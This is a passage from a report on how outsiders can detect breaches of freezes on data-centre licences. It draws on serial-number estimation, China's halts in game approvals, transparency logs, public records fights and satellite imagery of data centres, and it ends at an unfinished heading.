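An estimate from four documents is very uncertain. If the agency had used 40 numbers, there would be a 5% chance that four random licences all fell among the first 20, so the plausible total runs from 20 to about 40. The method did well in the war, but not every time. For August 1942 the statisticians estimated 327 tanks a month, spies reported 1,550, and German records later showed 342. For June 1940, however, Clark and colleagues' table gives a statistical estimate of 169 and a true figure of 122.

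An outsider may not know where the freeze falls in the series, because the last licence issued before it is not public. For this case, Clark and colleagues give the estimate N = s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the difference between the highest and lowest numbers found. In the example, s is 17 and the estimate rises to about 27. Clark and colleagues had not found this result in print, but *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) notes that the statistician Leo Goodman had already posed the same variant of the problem.

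The estimate assumes that the licences found are a random sample, which they seldom are. Documents leak over time, so an outsider is more likely to have licences from the first months of a freeze than from last week. The highest number found will then be too low, which makes the estimate too low as well. The numbers must also form one unbroken series. If an agency gives each regional office its own block of a thousand numbers, or restarts the numbering every January, the formula will give a meaningless result unless the outsider separates the series first.

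For data centres, the worst problem is probably that agencies number other permits in the same series. A county may use one series for all its building permits, so the 24 could be the four data centres and 20 garages. Renewals and refused applications can also use up numbers. Before quoting the estimate, an outsider should check what share of the numbers in the pre-freeze register belonged to new licences of the frozen kind. An agency could also defeat the method by assigning numbers at random.

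The estimate concerns only the size of a breach. One genuine licence of the frozen kind, granted after the cut-off and outside any exemption, is enough to show that a breach occurred.

### China's halts in video game approvals

Outsiders have twice been able to follow a freeze almost entirely from a published list. A company cannot legally publish and sell a video game in China without a licence, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese tech giant Tencent granted first video game licence in 18 months* (2022). The regulator publishes lists of the games it has approved, so when the lists stopped, companies and journalists could date the freeze from the last one.

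The first halt began in spring 2018. The Gaming Economy's *China's Government Ends 9-Month Freeze on New Game Approvals* reports no approvals from 28 March. The state broadcaster CGTN's *China restarts video game approvals after months-long freeze* (2019) dates the halt to April, which fits a last approval in late March. Reuters' *China restarts video game approvals after months-long freeze* (2018) reported that the regulator's website listed 80 newly approved games on 29 December.

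But approvals had resumed earlier. On 9 January 2019 the regulator listed 84 more games as approved in December 2018. Daniel Ahmad, an industry analyst quoted in KitGuru's *China is finally approving new video games after a nine month freeze* (2019), put the total at 164 since 19 December. A count of December's approvals on New Year's Day would have found fewer than half of them. Treating the publication date as the approval date would also have put the end of the freeze ten days late.

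The second halt followed the same pattern. Ye's *China’s video gaming industry on edge* reported that the regulator had published no list since the end of July 2021, a gap it put at 100 days. The next list came on Monday 11 April 2022. Jiangcheng's *China Releases New Video Game Licenses After a 263 Days Hiatus* (2022) gives a gap of 263 days, which puts the previous list on 22 July 2021. The April list had 45 games, all of which the regulator had licensed on Friday 8 April, according to Global Times' *China resumes licensing for new games after 8-month halt* (2022). Headlines put the halt at eight or nine months, and the dates give about eight and a half.

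Officials could keep issuing licences without publishing them, so a missing list does not prove that they have stopped. In China, secret game licences would have been hard to hide for long, because a licence is worth little unless the company sells the game, and anyone can check the titles in an app store against the published lists. A compute licence is easier to hide because the building may not appear for a year or more.

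Outsiders also used the lists to check for favouritism. In a stockbroker's note, *游戏版号审核重启，期待景气度持续回升*, Zhang (2019) compared the first 80 approvals with the companies' application dates and found that the regulator had largely followed the order of application. Tencent, the largest publisher, may therefore have been missing only because its games were further back in the queue. After the second halt, Tencent waited much longer than its rivals. Hong Kong Free Press reports that the company received no major licence between May 2021 and November 2022, seven months after the freeze had ended for others.

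Meanwhile, companies kept using older approvals. Games that already had licences continued to come out during the 2018 halt, as PocketGamer.biz's *China's games market is officially open for business again* notes, so a new release was not evidence of a breach, just as a new data centre would not be if its permit predated the freeze. Publishers also added maps and weapons to games already on sale. There was a grey market in licences too. A person familiar with the trade, cited in an October 2018 Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, said that companies were selling them for up to 500,000 yuan, then about $72,000. An outsider might have spotted such a sale by comparing the licence holder on the list with the company marketing the game.

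According to the same report, officials ran a "green channel" from at least August 2018 until October that let some companies charge players for unlicensed games during a one-month test. The lists left out these permissions, so anyone who relied on the lists alone would have thought the freeze stricter than it was. Benjamin Wu, an analyst in Shanghai, noticed that a Tencent game released in September was not among those licensed before March. The game had earned $8 million on Apple devices in a month, and Bloomberg's reporters could not say how Tencent had been able to charge for it. Tencent may have used the green channel, someone else's licence, or an approval that the regulator never listed.

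Annual totals would have been much less useful than the dated lists. China approved just under 2,000 domestic games in 2018, according to Statista's *Number of games approved in China per year*, nearly all of them in the first three months. Someone with only the annual total might have noticed that approvals were low, but not that they had stopped for almost nine months. A compute register that gave only yearly counts would have the same problem.

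### Registers that nobody can alter unseen

All the tests so far look for signs of tampering after the event, but a register can also be designed to make tampering evident. The best-developed example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates and the source of the timestamps that exposed WoSign. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify how it works and point out that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

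A log is a list whose operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them without detection. Anyone may submit a certificate, and the log returns a signed timestamp, which amounts to the operator's promise to include the certificate. If the certificate is later missing from the log, the holder of the timestamp has evidence that the operator broke the promise.

The log uses hashes to protect its entries against alteration. A hash is a short, fixed-length string calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different documents produce the same one. The log hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree. Altering one character in one entry changes the root, so an outsider who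 has saved last month's root can detect a change anywhere in last month's log.

An outsider can check that the log contains a particular licence without seeing the whole log. If the licence is the fourth of seven entries, the outsider hashes it, combines the result with the hash of the third entry, then with the hash that covers the first two, and then with the hash that covers the last three. If the final result matches the published root, the licence is in the log. The operator supplies the three other hashes, which are called an inclusion proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof would need only about 20 hashes.

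A consistency proof shows that an operator has added to a log without changing the existing entries. Suppose the log had four entries last week and now has seven. The operator supplies the hash that covers the three new entries, and the outsider combines it with last week's root and checks that the result equals this week's root. If the operator has changed, reordered or deleted any of the first four entries, no hash it could supply would produce a match.

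None of this stops an authority from issuing a bad certificate. Outside monitors have to detect it by regularly fetching all the new entries and looking for ones that should not exist, such as a certificate for their own website that they never requested. An operator can also cheat by showing different people different versions of the log, a problem Laurie and colleagues leave outside their specification. Monitors can catch this by comparing roots with each other, and a licensing agency could help by printing each week's root in the official gazette.

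A compute register may have only a few hundred entries, so anyone could download all of them every week, and the efficiency of the proofs would hardly matter. The main benefit would be the agency's signature. The agency could dispute a campaign group's saved copy of the register, but it could not plausibly deny in September a root hash that it had signed in July. Backdating would also become much harder. If officials added a licence in September and dated it 2 July, an outsider could prove that it had not been in the log in August. Amendments would have to be new entries, so the public could see an increase from 50 megawatts to 300 and where it came in the sequence.

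This would work only if the agency logged every licence promptly. Otherwise, backdating could be hard to prove. Only six of WoSign's 62 suspicious certificates contained timestamps that proved it, so for the rest investigators had to rely on the calendar and other circumstantial evidence.

A log also cannot reveal a licence that officials never enter in it. Web browsers can deal with the same problem in website certificates by rejecting any that lack a signed timestamp from a log, which makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless. A legislature could similarly make a compute licence void until the agency has logged it, and forbid utilities to connect a data centre whose licence has no timestamp. A secret licence would then be of little use to a company that needed the grid, but it could still be useful to one that generated its own power, unless gas suppliers and equipment sellers also had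 to check the log.

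## Getting access to the register and the files behind it

Most tests for backdating or hidden amendments need licence dates, numbers and capacities, but some agencies publish little more than the names of licence holders, and others publish nothing. An outsider then has to find out who holds the rest of the file and whether the law lets them withhold it.

### What an entry should contain

Location matters most, because without it nobody can match a licence to a building. A street address is enough for a finished data centre, but a construction site of several hundred acres may not have one, so the register should give coordinates or, preferably, the site boundary. It should give both the application date and the grant date, because a freeze may exempt projects based on either. It should also list the capacity in megawatts, which shows whether a size limit applies, and record the date of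 each amendment with the figures before and after. Finally, it should name the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately controls the company on the licence, because two applicants may have the same owner.

It is easy to forget to ask for records of refused applications. If a register shows no new licences, officials may be turning applicants away, or nobody may have applied, and an outsider can distinguish the two only by seeing the dated refusals. Refusals can also explain missing licence numbers. If a building goes up on a site that the agency refused, the outsider has good reason to ask what permission it has.

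### The oil and mining register as a model

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) sets a disclosure standard for oil, gas and mining, which governments adopt voluntarily. In the 2023 edition, EITI (2023), requirement 2.3 covers the register of licences, 2.4 covers contracts and 2.5 covers beneficial ownership. According to EITI (2021), written for the previous edition, the register must give each licence's holder, dates of application and award, duration and, for production licences, the commodity. It must also give the coordinates of the licence area if the government has collated them. Otherwise, the register must at least state the area's size and location, and the public must be able to get the coordinates from the responsible agency "without unreasonable fees and restrictions".

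Most of this list would suit a compute register, with megawatts in place of the commodity. Its main omission is refusals.

Outsiders have already used published licence data to monitor companies. According to EITI guidance, the campaign group Publish What You Pay Indonesia took licence coordinates from EITI reports and gave drones to a Dayak community in West Kalimantan so that residents could check whether companies were working inside their permitted areas. EITI also suggests checking the time between application and award for red flags.

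Countries meet the standard unevenly. In the United Kingdom, UK EITI's *Contract and Licence Transparency* lists application dates and licence transfers among the things not yet disclosed. Officials suggested that if the oil and gas regulator had no record of the application dates, it could use the closing date of the licensing round, according to a meeting note by UK EITI (2024). This would be tolerable for oil, where companies apply by a common deadline, but useless for data centres, whose developers apply whenever they are ready. Scotland publishes no dates for onshore oil and gas, on the ground that it has issued no new licences since before February 2018, but an outsider would need the dates to confirm this. Guyana was further behind. In January 2023 its natural resources minister was still promising public registers of mining contracts and of beneficial owners, as Kaieteur News (2023)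 reported.

An outsider can't tell from a government's membership of EITI which fields its register contains. EITI suggests in its guidance asking whether the register includes every licence, who updates it and how often.

### Ways to get the rest

Searching an open portal is the easiest method, and FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen used it in Texas. Where there is no portal, an outsider can file a request under a public records or freedom of information law. It helps to ask for something an official can find, such as every air permit application for a named site and the date each was received, rather than "all documents about data centres".

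Even so, requests often fail. Two Indiana news organisations, the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism and the Limestone Post, asked 26 communities for records on data centres. Twelve said they had none and twelve never replied, according to Indiana Public Media's *How NDAs are hiding data center details from the public* (2026). A town that says it has no records may be telling the truth, because the state, the county or a utility may hold them, so it is worth sending the same request to every body that deals with the project.

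The Aarhus Convention gives the public in Europe and parts of Asia a right to environmental information, but the United States has not joined it. To protect commercial confidentiality, authorities may refuse a request, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. They have less room to withhold information on emissions. A request for the emissions of a site's backup generators is therefore more likely to succeed than a request for its electricity contract, and the number and size of the generators give a rough idea of the site's capacity.

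Legislators can ask in public, which makes it more embarrassing not to answer. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned Amazon's secrecy agreements with local governments in October 2026, and that the company dropped them within days. The questions may not have been the cause, since Microsoft had made the same change in March.

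Leaks can reveal a licence that officials left off the register. Construction workers are one likely source. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, said at a conference that workers tell the whole town about a confidential project, making it "the worst kept secret ever". A journalist can't prove a breach with a rumour from a building site, but can use it to work out which file to request.

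All these routes work better for buildings than for chips, because US law keeps export licence applications confidential.

### Forest Watch Indonesia's victory in court

An outsider can also sue for access, though winning may not be enough to get it. In 2015 the campaign group Forest Watch Indonesia (FWI) won a case over logging permits, according to Norad's *Improved access to forest information in Indonesia*. The same year it asked the land ministry for the files on plantation licences (HGUs). Each file names the company and gives the boundaries, coordinates and area of its land.

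Mongabay's *Indonesian Supreme Court orders Jokowi administration to hand over palm oil permit* (2017) reports that the ministry was willing to release the boundaries but not the companies' names, arguing that naming them would violate their privacy. Indonesia's information commission ruled for FWI in 2016, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in March 2017. FWI planned to scan the paper files and put them online. A year later, according to Mongabay's *Public access to Indonesian plantation data still mired in bureaucracy* (2018), it had received only letters saying that the ministry was discussing the matter internally.

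The ministry then asked for a further court review and kept withholding the files, citing the pending case. It lost in March 2020, although FWI did not receive formal notice for another year. Mongabay's *Final court ruling orders Indonesian government to publish HGU palm oil plantation* (2021) reports that the national ombudsman told the ministry in 2019 that the Supreme Court's ruling was binding. The ministry answered in 2020 that it was protecting national interests, and the ombudsman repeated its demand in May 2021. The land minister, Sofyan Djalil, maintained that the files were the companies' private property. The ministry's reasons kept changing, so its original concern for privacy probably did not decide whether it released the files.

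Other applicants did no better. Greenpeace won a ruling in February 2020 for the licences in Papua and West Papua, but more than a year later the ministry had handed over nothing. Even the environment ministry repeatedly asked for the maps without success, so it used satellite images to look for irregularities. At a hearing in March 2021, members of parliament urged Sofyan to publish the data. The only route Mongabay describes that clearly worked was intervention by the anti-corruption commission, which got the government's own mapping agency the files it needed and also helped West Papua's agriculture department.

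FWI received tables without maps, but its campaigner Agung Ady Setiawan said the group could not use them to check individual plantations. It had also collected fragments of the licence data from the ministry's website before the ministry took them down. FWI used these to calculate that only 323,000 of at least 2.9 million hectares of oil palm plantations in Papua, about 11%, had proper HGU licences, according to The Jakarta Post's *Court orders landholding data disclosure* (2020). In West Papua the share was 29%. The true shares may have been higher, because plantations whose licences were missing from the fragments would have looked unlicensed. FWI acknowledged this and published the figures partly in the hope that the ministry would correct them.

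The file format can matter as much as the right to the data. In February 2017 a court let Indonesia's forestry ministry refuse to give Greenpeace forest maps in shapefile format, as The Jakarta Post's *Forest cover maps to remain confidential* (2017) reported. A shapefile stores boundaries as coordinates, so a computer can lay one map over another. Someone working from a printed map or a picture has to trace the boundaries by hand, which introduces errors. A request for licence data should therefore specify the file format.

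The dispute was still going on in August 2023. A palm oil industry representative quoted by APSN (2023) said that the ministry owned the digital files and that companies had received only paper copies. Companies had made their own maps, but he refused to publish them in case they differed from the official ones. The ministry does not seem to have released the full maps since.

Six years of litigation would outlast nearly all the American freezes. A group that wants to use the files to check a freeze should ask for them before the freeze begins, and should treat a lawsuit as a way to get better access next time.

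### Maryland's dashboard

Maryland has ordered something close to a proper register of large data centres. On 23 September 2026 Governor Wes Moore signed an executive order on data centres of 25 megawatts or more. It applies once a developer seeks a permit, an incentive or a letter of support from the state. CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy* reports that a public website, updated monthly, will show each project's location, developer, parent company, projected power demand and water use. It will also name the anchor tenant, the main company renting the site, if the developer has disclosed one. FOX 5 DC's *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development* reports that the website will also list the state actions requested, the state's determinations, the developer's commitments and annual reports.

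The site does not seem to have been running by 10 October, less than three weeks after the order. Once it opens, its monthly updates will make it easy to save dated copies. The published lists of fields do not mention application dates or amendments, and the site would be much less useful for checking a cut-off without them. A parent company is also not always the beneficial owner, since someone else may own it.

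Baltimore County extended its own freeze through 2027 in the same week as the order, which does not itself freeze anything. The dashboard could help residents there see which projects had applications in for state permits while the county was refusing them, though it would not show projects that needed no state permit.

### The European Union's confidential database

The EU already collects much of what an outsider would want. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. But under Article 5 of the regulation, the public gets only national and EU totals, while the European Commission can see data on every site and each government can see data on sites in its own country, as Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* explains. Article 5 also declares all data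 on individual sites commercially confidential, so nobody can obtain them through an information request.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope both proposed this clause, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Schmidt and Joyner also obtained an email from early 2025 in which a senior Commission figure reminded national authorities that they had to keep the data secret.

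An outsider could learn almost nothing about a freeze from national totals. Electricity use can rise for years after a freeze begins, as companies fill buildings they already had permission to build. The totals are also incomplete, since only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026. If twice as many reported next year, the reported total could double even if nothing new were built.

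The clause may not survive a legal challenge. Landmark Chambers cites a 2010 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh disclosure against secrecy in each case. A legislature may set criteria but may not do the weighing in advance. The committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention reached a similar conclusion about Slovakia, whose nuclear authority had declared whole categories of information confidential. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the data centre clause could break EU transparency rules. Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that members of the European Parliament have demanded that the Commission drop it. National authorities will presumably keep following the clause until a court strikes it down or the Commission removes it.

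In September 2026 the Commission proposed a public label for each site. The first labels would be due by 15 August 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected within two months. The label would grade the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. An outsider who knew the server load could use the PUE to estimate the whole site's demand, but only roughly, because the PUE is an annual average. The label would not show total electricity use, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. All other site data would stay confidential, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026).

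The label would also come too late to reveal unlicensed construction, because operators don't have to report on a site until it is running. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

### Non-disclosure agreements

In the United States, officials have often signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with developers before residents know that a project exists. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had an NDA, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. In Morgan County, Indiana, the commissioners approved rezoning for a 391-acre site in February 2025, but Google did not identify itself as the developer until October. The secrecy can last into permitting, as it did in Hermantown, Minnesota, where the company's name and the site's power and water use were still secret at that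 stage, according to Route Fifty (2025).

A records request showed that Wisconsin's economic development agency had signed NDAs for at least five data center projects, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Use of NDAs for Wisconsin data centers wider than previously known* (2026). The agency signed one for a proposal in Menomonie 23 months before the city announced it, and one for Beaver Dam 19 months before. Three of the five projects were in communities with no local NDA, so residents who asked only their town would have found no NDA.

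The same shell company, Balloonist LLC, signed the Menomonie and Beaver Dam agreements in August 2023. The Beaver Dam project turned out to be Meta's. Someone who had seen both agreements could have guessed the two projects were connected, though a shared shell company doesn't prove they have the same owner.

An NDA between officials and a developer can make it harder for outsiders to detect a backdated application. If an application dated before the cut-off first appears months afterwards, an outsider would normally suspect backdating. But the Menomonie project existed for nearly two years without a public announcement, so officials who had backdated a file could plausibly blame an NDA for the silence. Signing an NDA during a freeze does not itself break the freeze, since officials may usually talk to a developer whose project has to wait.

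By 21 August 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against nondisclosure agreements for data centres, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure for data centres (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). A Minnesota House committee rejected a ban in April after business groups testified (Minnesota Women's Press, *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*). Utah's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026) would have made the agreements void and required officials to publish them. Another state's bill would have let an agency revoke the permit of a company that had signed one (News From The States). That penalty would probably deter companies more than voiding an agreement they no longer needed.

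Governors and local officials have moved faster. Pennsylvania's governor prohibited NDAs for data centre projects in August, according to Conduit Street's *Pennsylvania data center order puts local approval first* (2026), and Maryland ordered state agencies in September to stop signing them. Eugene, Oregon, banned its employees from signing them, although staff had never done so, according to Moore's *Eugene bans city employees from signing non-disclosure agreements for data centers* (2026). On 18 September Virginia barred executive agencies from making or enforcing agreements that hide material facts about proposed data centres, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Launches Data Center Accountability Framework* (2026). Most existing agreements there remain in force, and an order to state agencies does not bind the localities that signed the 25 agreements above.

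Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have promised to give up NDAs with local governments, though OpenAI still protects some business information. Saxena points out that the promises don't always cover partners and contractors. For example, OpenAI's partners on a Wisconsin project still have two agreements in effect with the state agency.

### How much secrecy a developer needs

Developers have some good reasons for confidentiality. McDonald says they usually approach a town while still comparing sites, and don't want rivals or neighbouring towns to know which properties they are considering. They may also want to keep a tenant's identity, the financing and the engineering designs secret. Microsoft told the Commission that competitors could use figures for each site's electricity use to see where demand was strongest, and that attackers could use its bandwidth figures to work out how much traffic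 they needed to overwhelm it.

An outsider checking a freeze needs the location, dates, licensed capacity and owner, but not the bandwidth, floor plan or hourly electricity use. The Commission's proposal of September 2026 would end the collection of traffic data, which would remove much of Microsoft's security argument. Licensed capacity reveals something to competitors, but Maryland has decided to publish projected power demand for each large project anyway. A military site may have a better claim to secrecy, and the number of such exemptions could be published without their locations.

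Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* also reports the argument that NDAs help developers comply with insider-trading rules. Publishing the information they cover to everyone at once would also prevent officials from trading on it.

Personal data need separate treatment. Britain's oil and gas regulator removes signatures from the licences it publishes, and outsiders lose little useful information as a result. They would lose much more if the beneficial owner, who is often a private individual, were removed. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to ownership registers, because the rule interfered too much with privacy. A compute register could give each owner a code instead of a name, so that outsiders could see when one person controlled two applicants without learning who it was.

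Delayed release is the most promising compromise, provided that the delay ends before officials decide. According to the AI Now Institute, every non-disclosure agreement in Pima County, Arizona, expires 90 days before a public body votes, and the county must then disclose all the details. A developer can compare sites in private, and residents still have three months to read the file.

Delaying publication alone would not prevent backdating, but an agency could address that by publishing a hash of each confidential application on the day it arrived. When the agency later released the file, anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the document had existed on that date and had not changed. The file would need to include a long random number, or a competitor could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

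Coarse coordinates are a worse compromise. Rounding to a tenth of a degree places a Maryland site in a box about 11 kilometres by 9. This is enough to count licences by district, but a box that size around Ashburn, Virginia, contains dozens of data centres, and an outsider could not tell which of them the licence covered. FWI had the same difficulty with its tables. Rounding also does little to hide a site once construction begins, because a large data centre is visible from the air. Before then, delayed release would hide the location better.

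An agency could instead show the full files only to accredited researchers, who would report whether they had found a breach without publishing the details. This might suit military sites and genuine trade secrets. But the agency under suspicion would probably choose the researchers, and nobody else could repeat their work. It would be most likely to turn away campaign groups and foreign governments, which have the most reason to distrust it. The researchers would also need a right to the files that a court could enforce quickly. Indonesia's land ministry refused to give the maps even to the environment ministry, which had better credentials than any researcher.

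## What satellite and aerial images show about data centres

An outsider who can't get the licence files can still look at the site. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, mostly in the open, and satellites photograph it throughout. The images show land, buildings and outdoor equipment, and an outsider can roughly estimate from the equipment how much power the site could use.

### Resolution, revisit time and cost

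The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same place every five days and provide free images at 10-metre resolution, according to *Space to Policy* (2024), a study of monitoring brick kilns from space. The company Planet offers daily images at 3 metres. The sharpest commercial satellites reach about 30 centimetres, and Imago's textbook chapter *Satellite imagery data* gives 31 centimetres for one of them, WorldView-3.

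A building of 100,000 square metres covers 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels, so a new one is easy to see. A cooling fan 5.5 metres across is smaller than one of those pixels, but it is about 18 pixels wide in an image with 30-centimetre resolution.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of sharp commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and of a recent high-resolution image at anything from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Even at the lowest price, one image of a 1,000-square-kilometre county would cost $15,000. It is cheaper to look for changes in the free, coarser images first and buy sharp ones only of the places that have changed. Google Earth shows sharp images for free, but the user can't choose the date.

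Cloud lengthens the gap between usable images. If it spoils three passes in five, Sentinel-2 provides a usable image about every 12 days. This gap matters for a freeze like the one in the New York legislature's bill, which exempts projects that have already started construction. If a field is untouched in an image from ten days before the cut-off and cleared in one from ten days after, the images can't show whether the project is exempt.

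An outsider can usually buy old images, so someone who first becomes suspicious in October can still get a picture from July. The Federation of American Scientists finds older images easier to obtain than new ones.

### From cleared land to cooling equipment

Construction follows a fairly regular order. Builders clear the land, mark out the halls and lay foundations, then put up the steel frame, roof and walls. Cooling and electrical equipment comes near the end, followed by testing.

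Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show land being cleared, but a harvested field can look similar because it also turns from green to brown. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used these images to study the 42 largest American sites and found that about 60% of their combined footprint had been cropland. Comparing each image with one from the same season a year earlier helps to distinguish clearing from harvest. The cleared land may still be for a warehouse or a housing estate rather than a data centre.

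The foundations sometimes show where the rows of server racks will stand, which gives an early hint of the site's capacity. The roof then hides this layout permanently. From above, a finished data hall looks much like a warehouse, with a large, flat, pale roof. If such a building has loading bays and trucks along its edges but no other equipment, that suggests it is a warehouse.

The research organisation Epoch AI maps the largest AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which steps down high-voltage power from the grid. Cooling units are rectangular with fans on top. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, while cooling towers have a few large ones. Backup generators stand in rows beside the building and have no fans. An American substation usually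 looks like a grey slab covered in metal boxes and cables, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors.

Since this equipment arrives late, an outsider relying on images alone may not be sure that a building is a data centre until it is nearly finished. A permit application or zoning dispute will often confirm the building's purpose a year earlier.

### Ajman: steelwork that was not there

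The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna Data Centers' announcements with images of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a marked-out perimeter and a dark line of disturbed earth, which supports the company's statement.

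The images don't fit the next claim, Khazna's statement on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on 3 April, shows unfinished foundations, with large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. That image can't refute the claim alone, but later ones do. In late May and June builders were still covering the foundation layer with what look like concrete slabs, and on 22 August the metal framework was only nearing completion. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even then, most readers would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

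Khazna also changed its opening date. In October 2024 it promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it said the first phase would open in December 2026.

Khazna faced no freeze and may have wanted good publicity. A developer facing a cut-off would have a stronger reason to exaggerate its progress, because work already under way may qualify a project for an exemption. An outsider could check such a claim by buying one or two images.

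### Heat and radar

Ordinary images are poor evidence of whether a finished site is running. Cars in the car park, for example, show only that staff are there. But servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a thermal sensor can detect from above. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings whose temperature varies little through the day, because the chips and cooling run constantly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared especially promising for finding concealed sites, but note that an operator could put a site underground or pump its heat into a large body of water to avoid detection.

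There is less evidence from practice. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, published an investigation that used 25 years of satellite images to show a heat island around the Antel data centre in Pando, Uruguay. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. These images show that large sites give off detectable heat. But people already knew where both sites were, so the images don't show that anyone could tell a hidden site from other heat sources, such as steelworks and bakeries.

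Sharp thermal images are also scarce. The camera on HotSat-1, the satellite that photographed Rockdale, later failed, according to the space newsletter Payload. Its successor was launched on 30 March 2026 and can resolve 3.5 metres. For now, thermal images are probably most useful for showing when a known building starts up. This would help check a freeze like the one in Edmond, Oklahoma, which covers operating a data centre as well as building one.

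Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud. According to the website New Space Economy, the European Sentinel-1 satellites have a resolution of 5 by 20 metres and return about every six days. Their images are too coarse for counting chillers, but they might show that a large structure went up during a cloudy month. That would help narrow down the construction date if the nearest clear optical images were taken on either side of a cut-off.

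### Reading Colossus feature by feature

The Federation of American Scientists used an image from October 2025 to identify the parts of Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its models. The main hall is recognisable by its size, its central position and the equipment around it. Unusually, the site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Gas turbines with round exhaust stacks stand in neat rows, and an earlier aerial survey had shown more turbines than xAI's permits allowed. A yard full of containers suggests that building work continued after the site opened, so outsiders should keep checking a data centre for expansion once it is running.

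Three substations are visible. The local utility had published an annotated image that listed one at 8 megawatts and a second, then only planned, at 150 megawatts. The third is about the same size as the second, so the study inferred that it also has a capacity of 150 megawatts. In May 2025 the utility said it expected to supply xAI with an additional 150 megawatts, for a total of 300, which supports this estimate.

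The utility had announced the extra power before the satellite took the picture, so this was not a blind test. The inference also depended on the utility's label for the second substation. Without that label, the analyst would have known that the two substations were alike but not how much power either could carry.

### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI has a more general method, which estimates a data centre's power use from its cooling equipment. The heat a data centre must remove is about equal to the power it uses. The analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans and the floor space. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these details into the heat that each unit can remove.

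At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A model estimated the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states how much water the towers can circulate, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual method.

The next step is to convert cooling into electrical power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

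Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead is a little above 1 because the coolers must also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is the ratio in the EU's proposed label, measured at full capacity instead of averaged over a year. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. With an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1, the Omaha building would have about 191 megawatts of IT power and 230 megawatts in total.

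Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network. For many chips, it calculates this by multiplying the chip's own power by 1.74. If the chips in a 191-megawatt building used one kilowatt each, there would be about 110,000 of them. Epoch then multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, and converts the total into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If the chips in the example were twice as fast as an H100, the building would equal about 220,000 H100s.

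Satellite and aerial images usually don't help identify the chips in a data centre. Unless the company has disclosed the type, Epoch infers it from what the owner is likely to have bought in the previous quarter. A wrong guess wouldn't affect the power estimate but could badly distort the estimate of computing capacity.

### How accurate the estimates are

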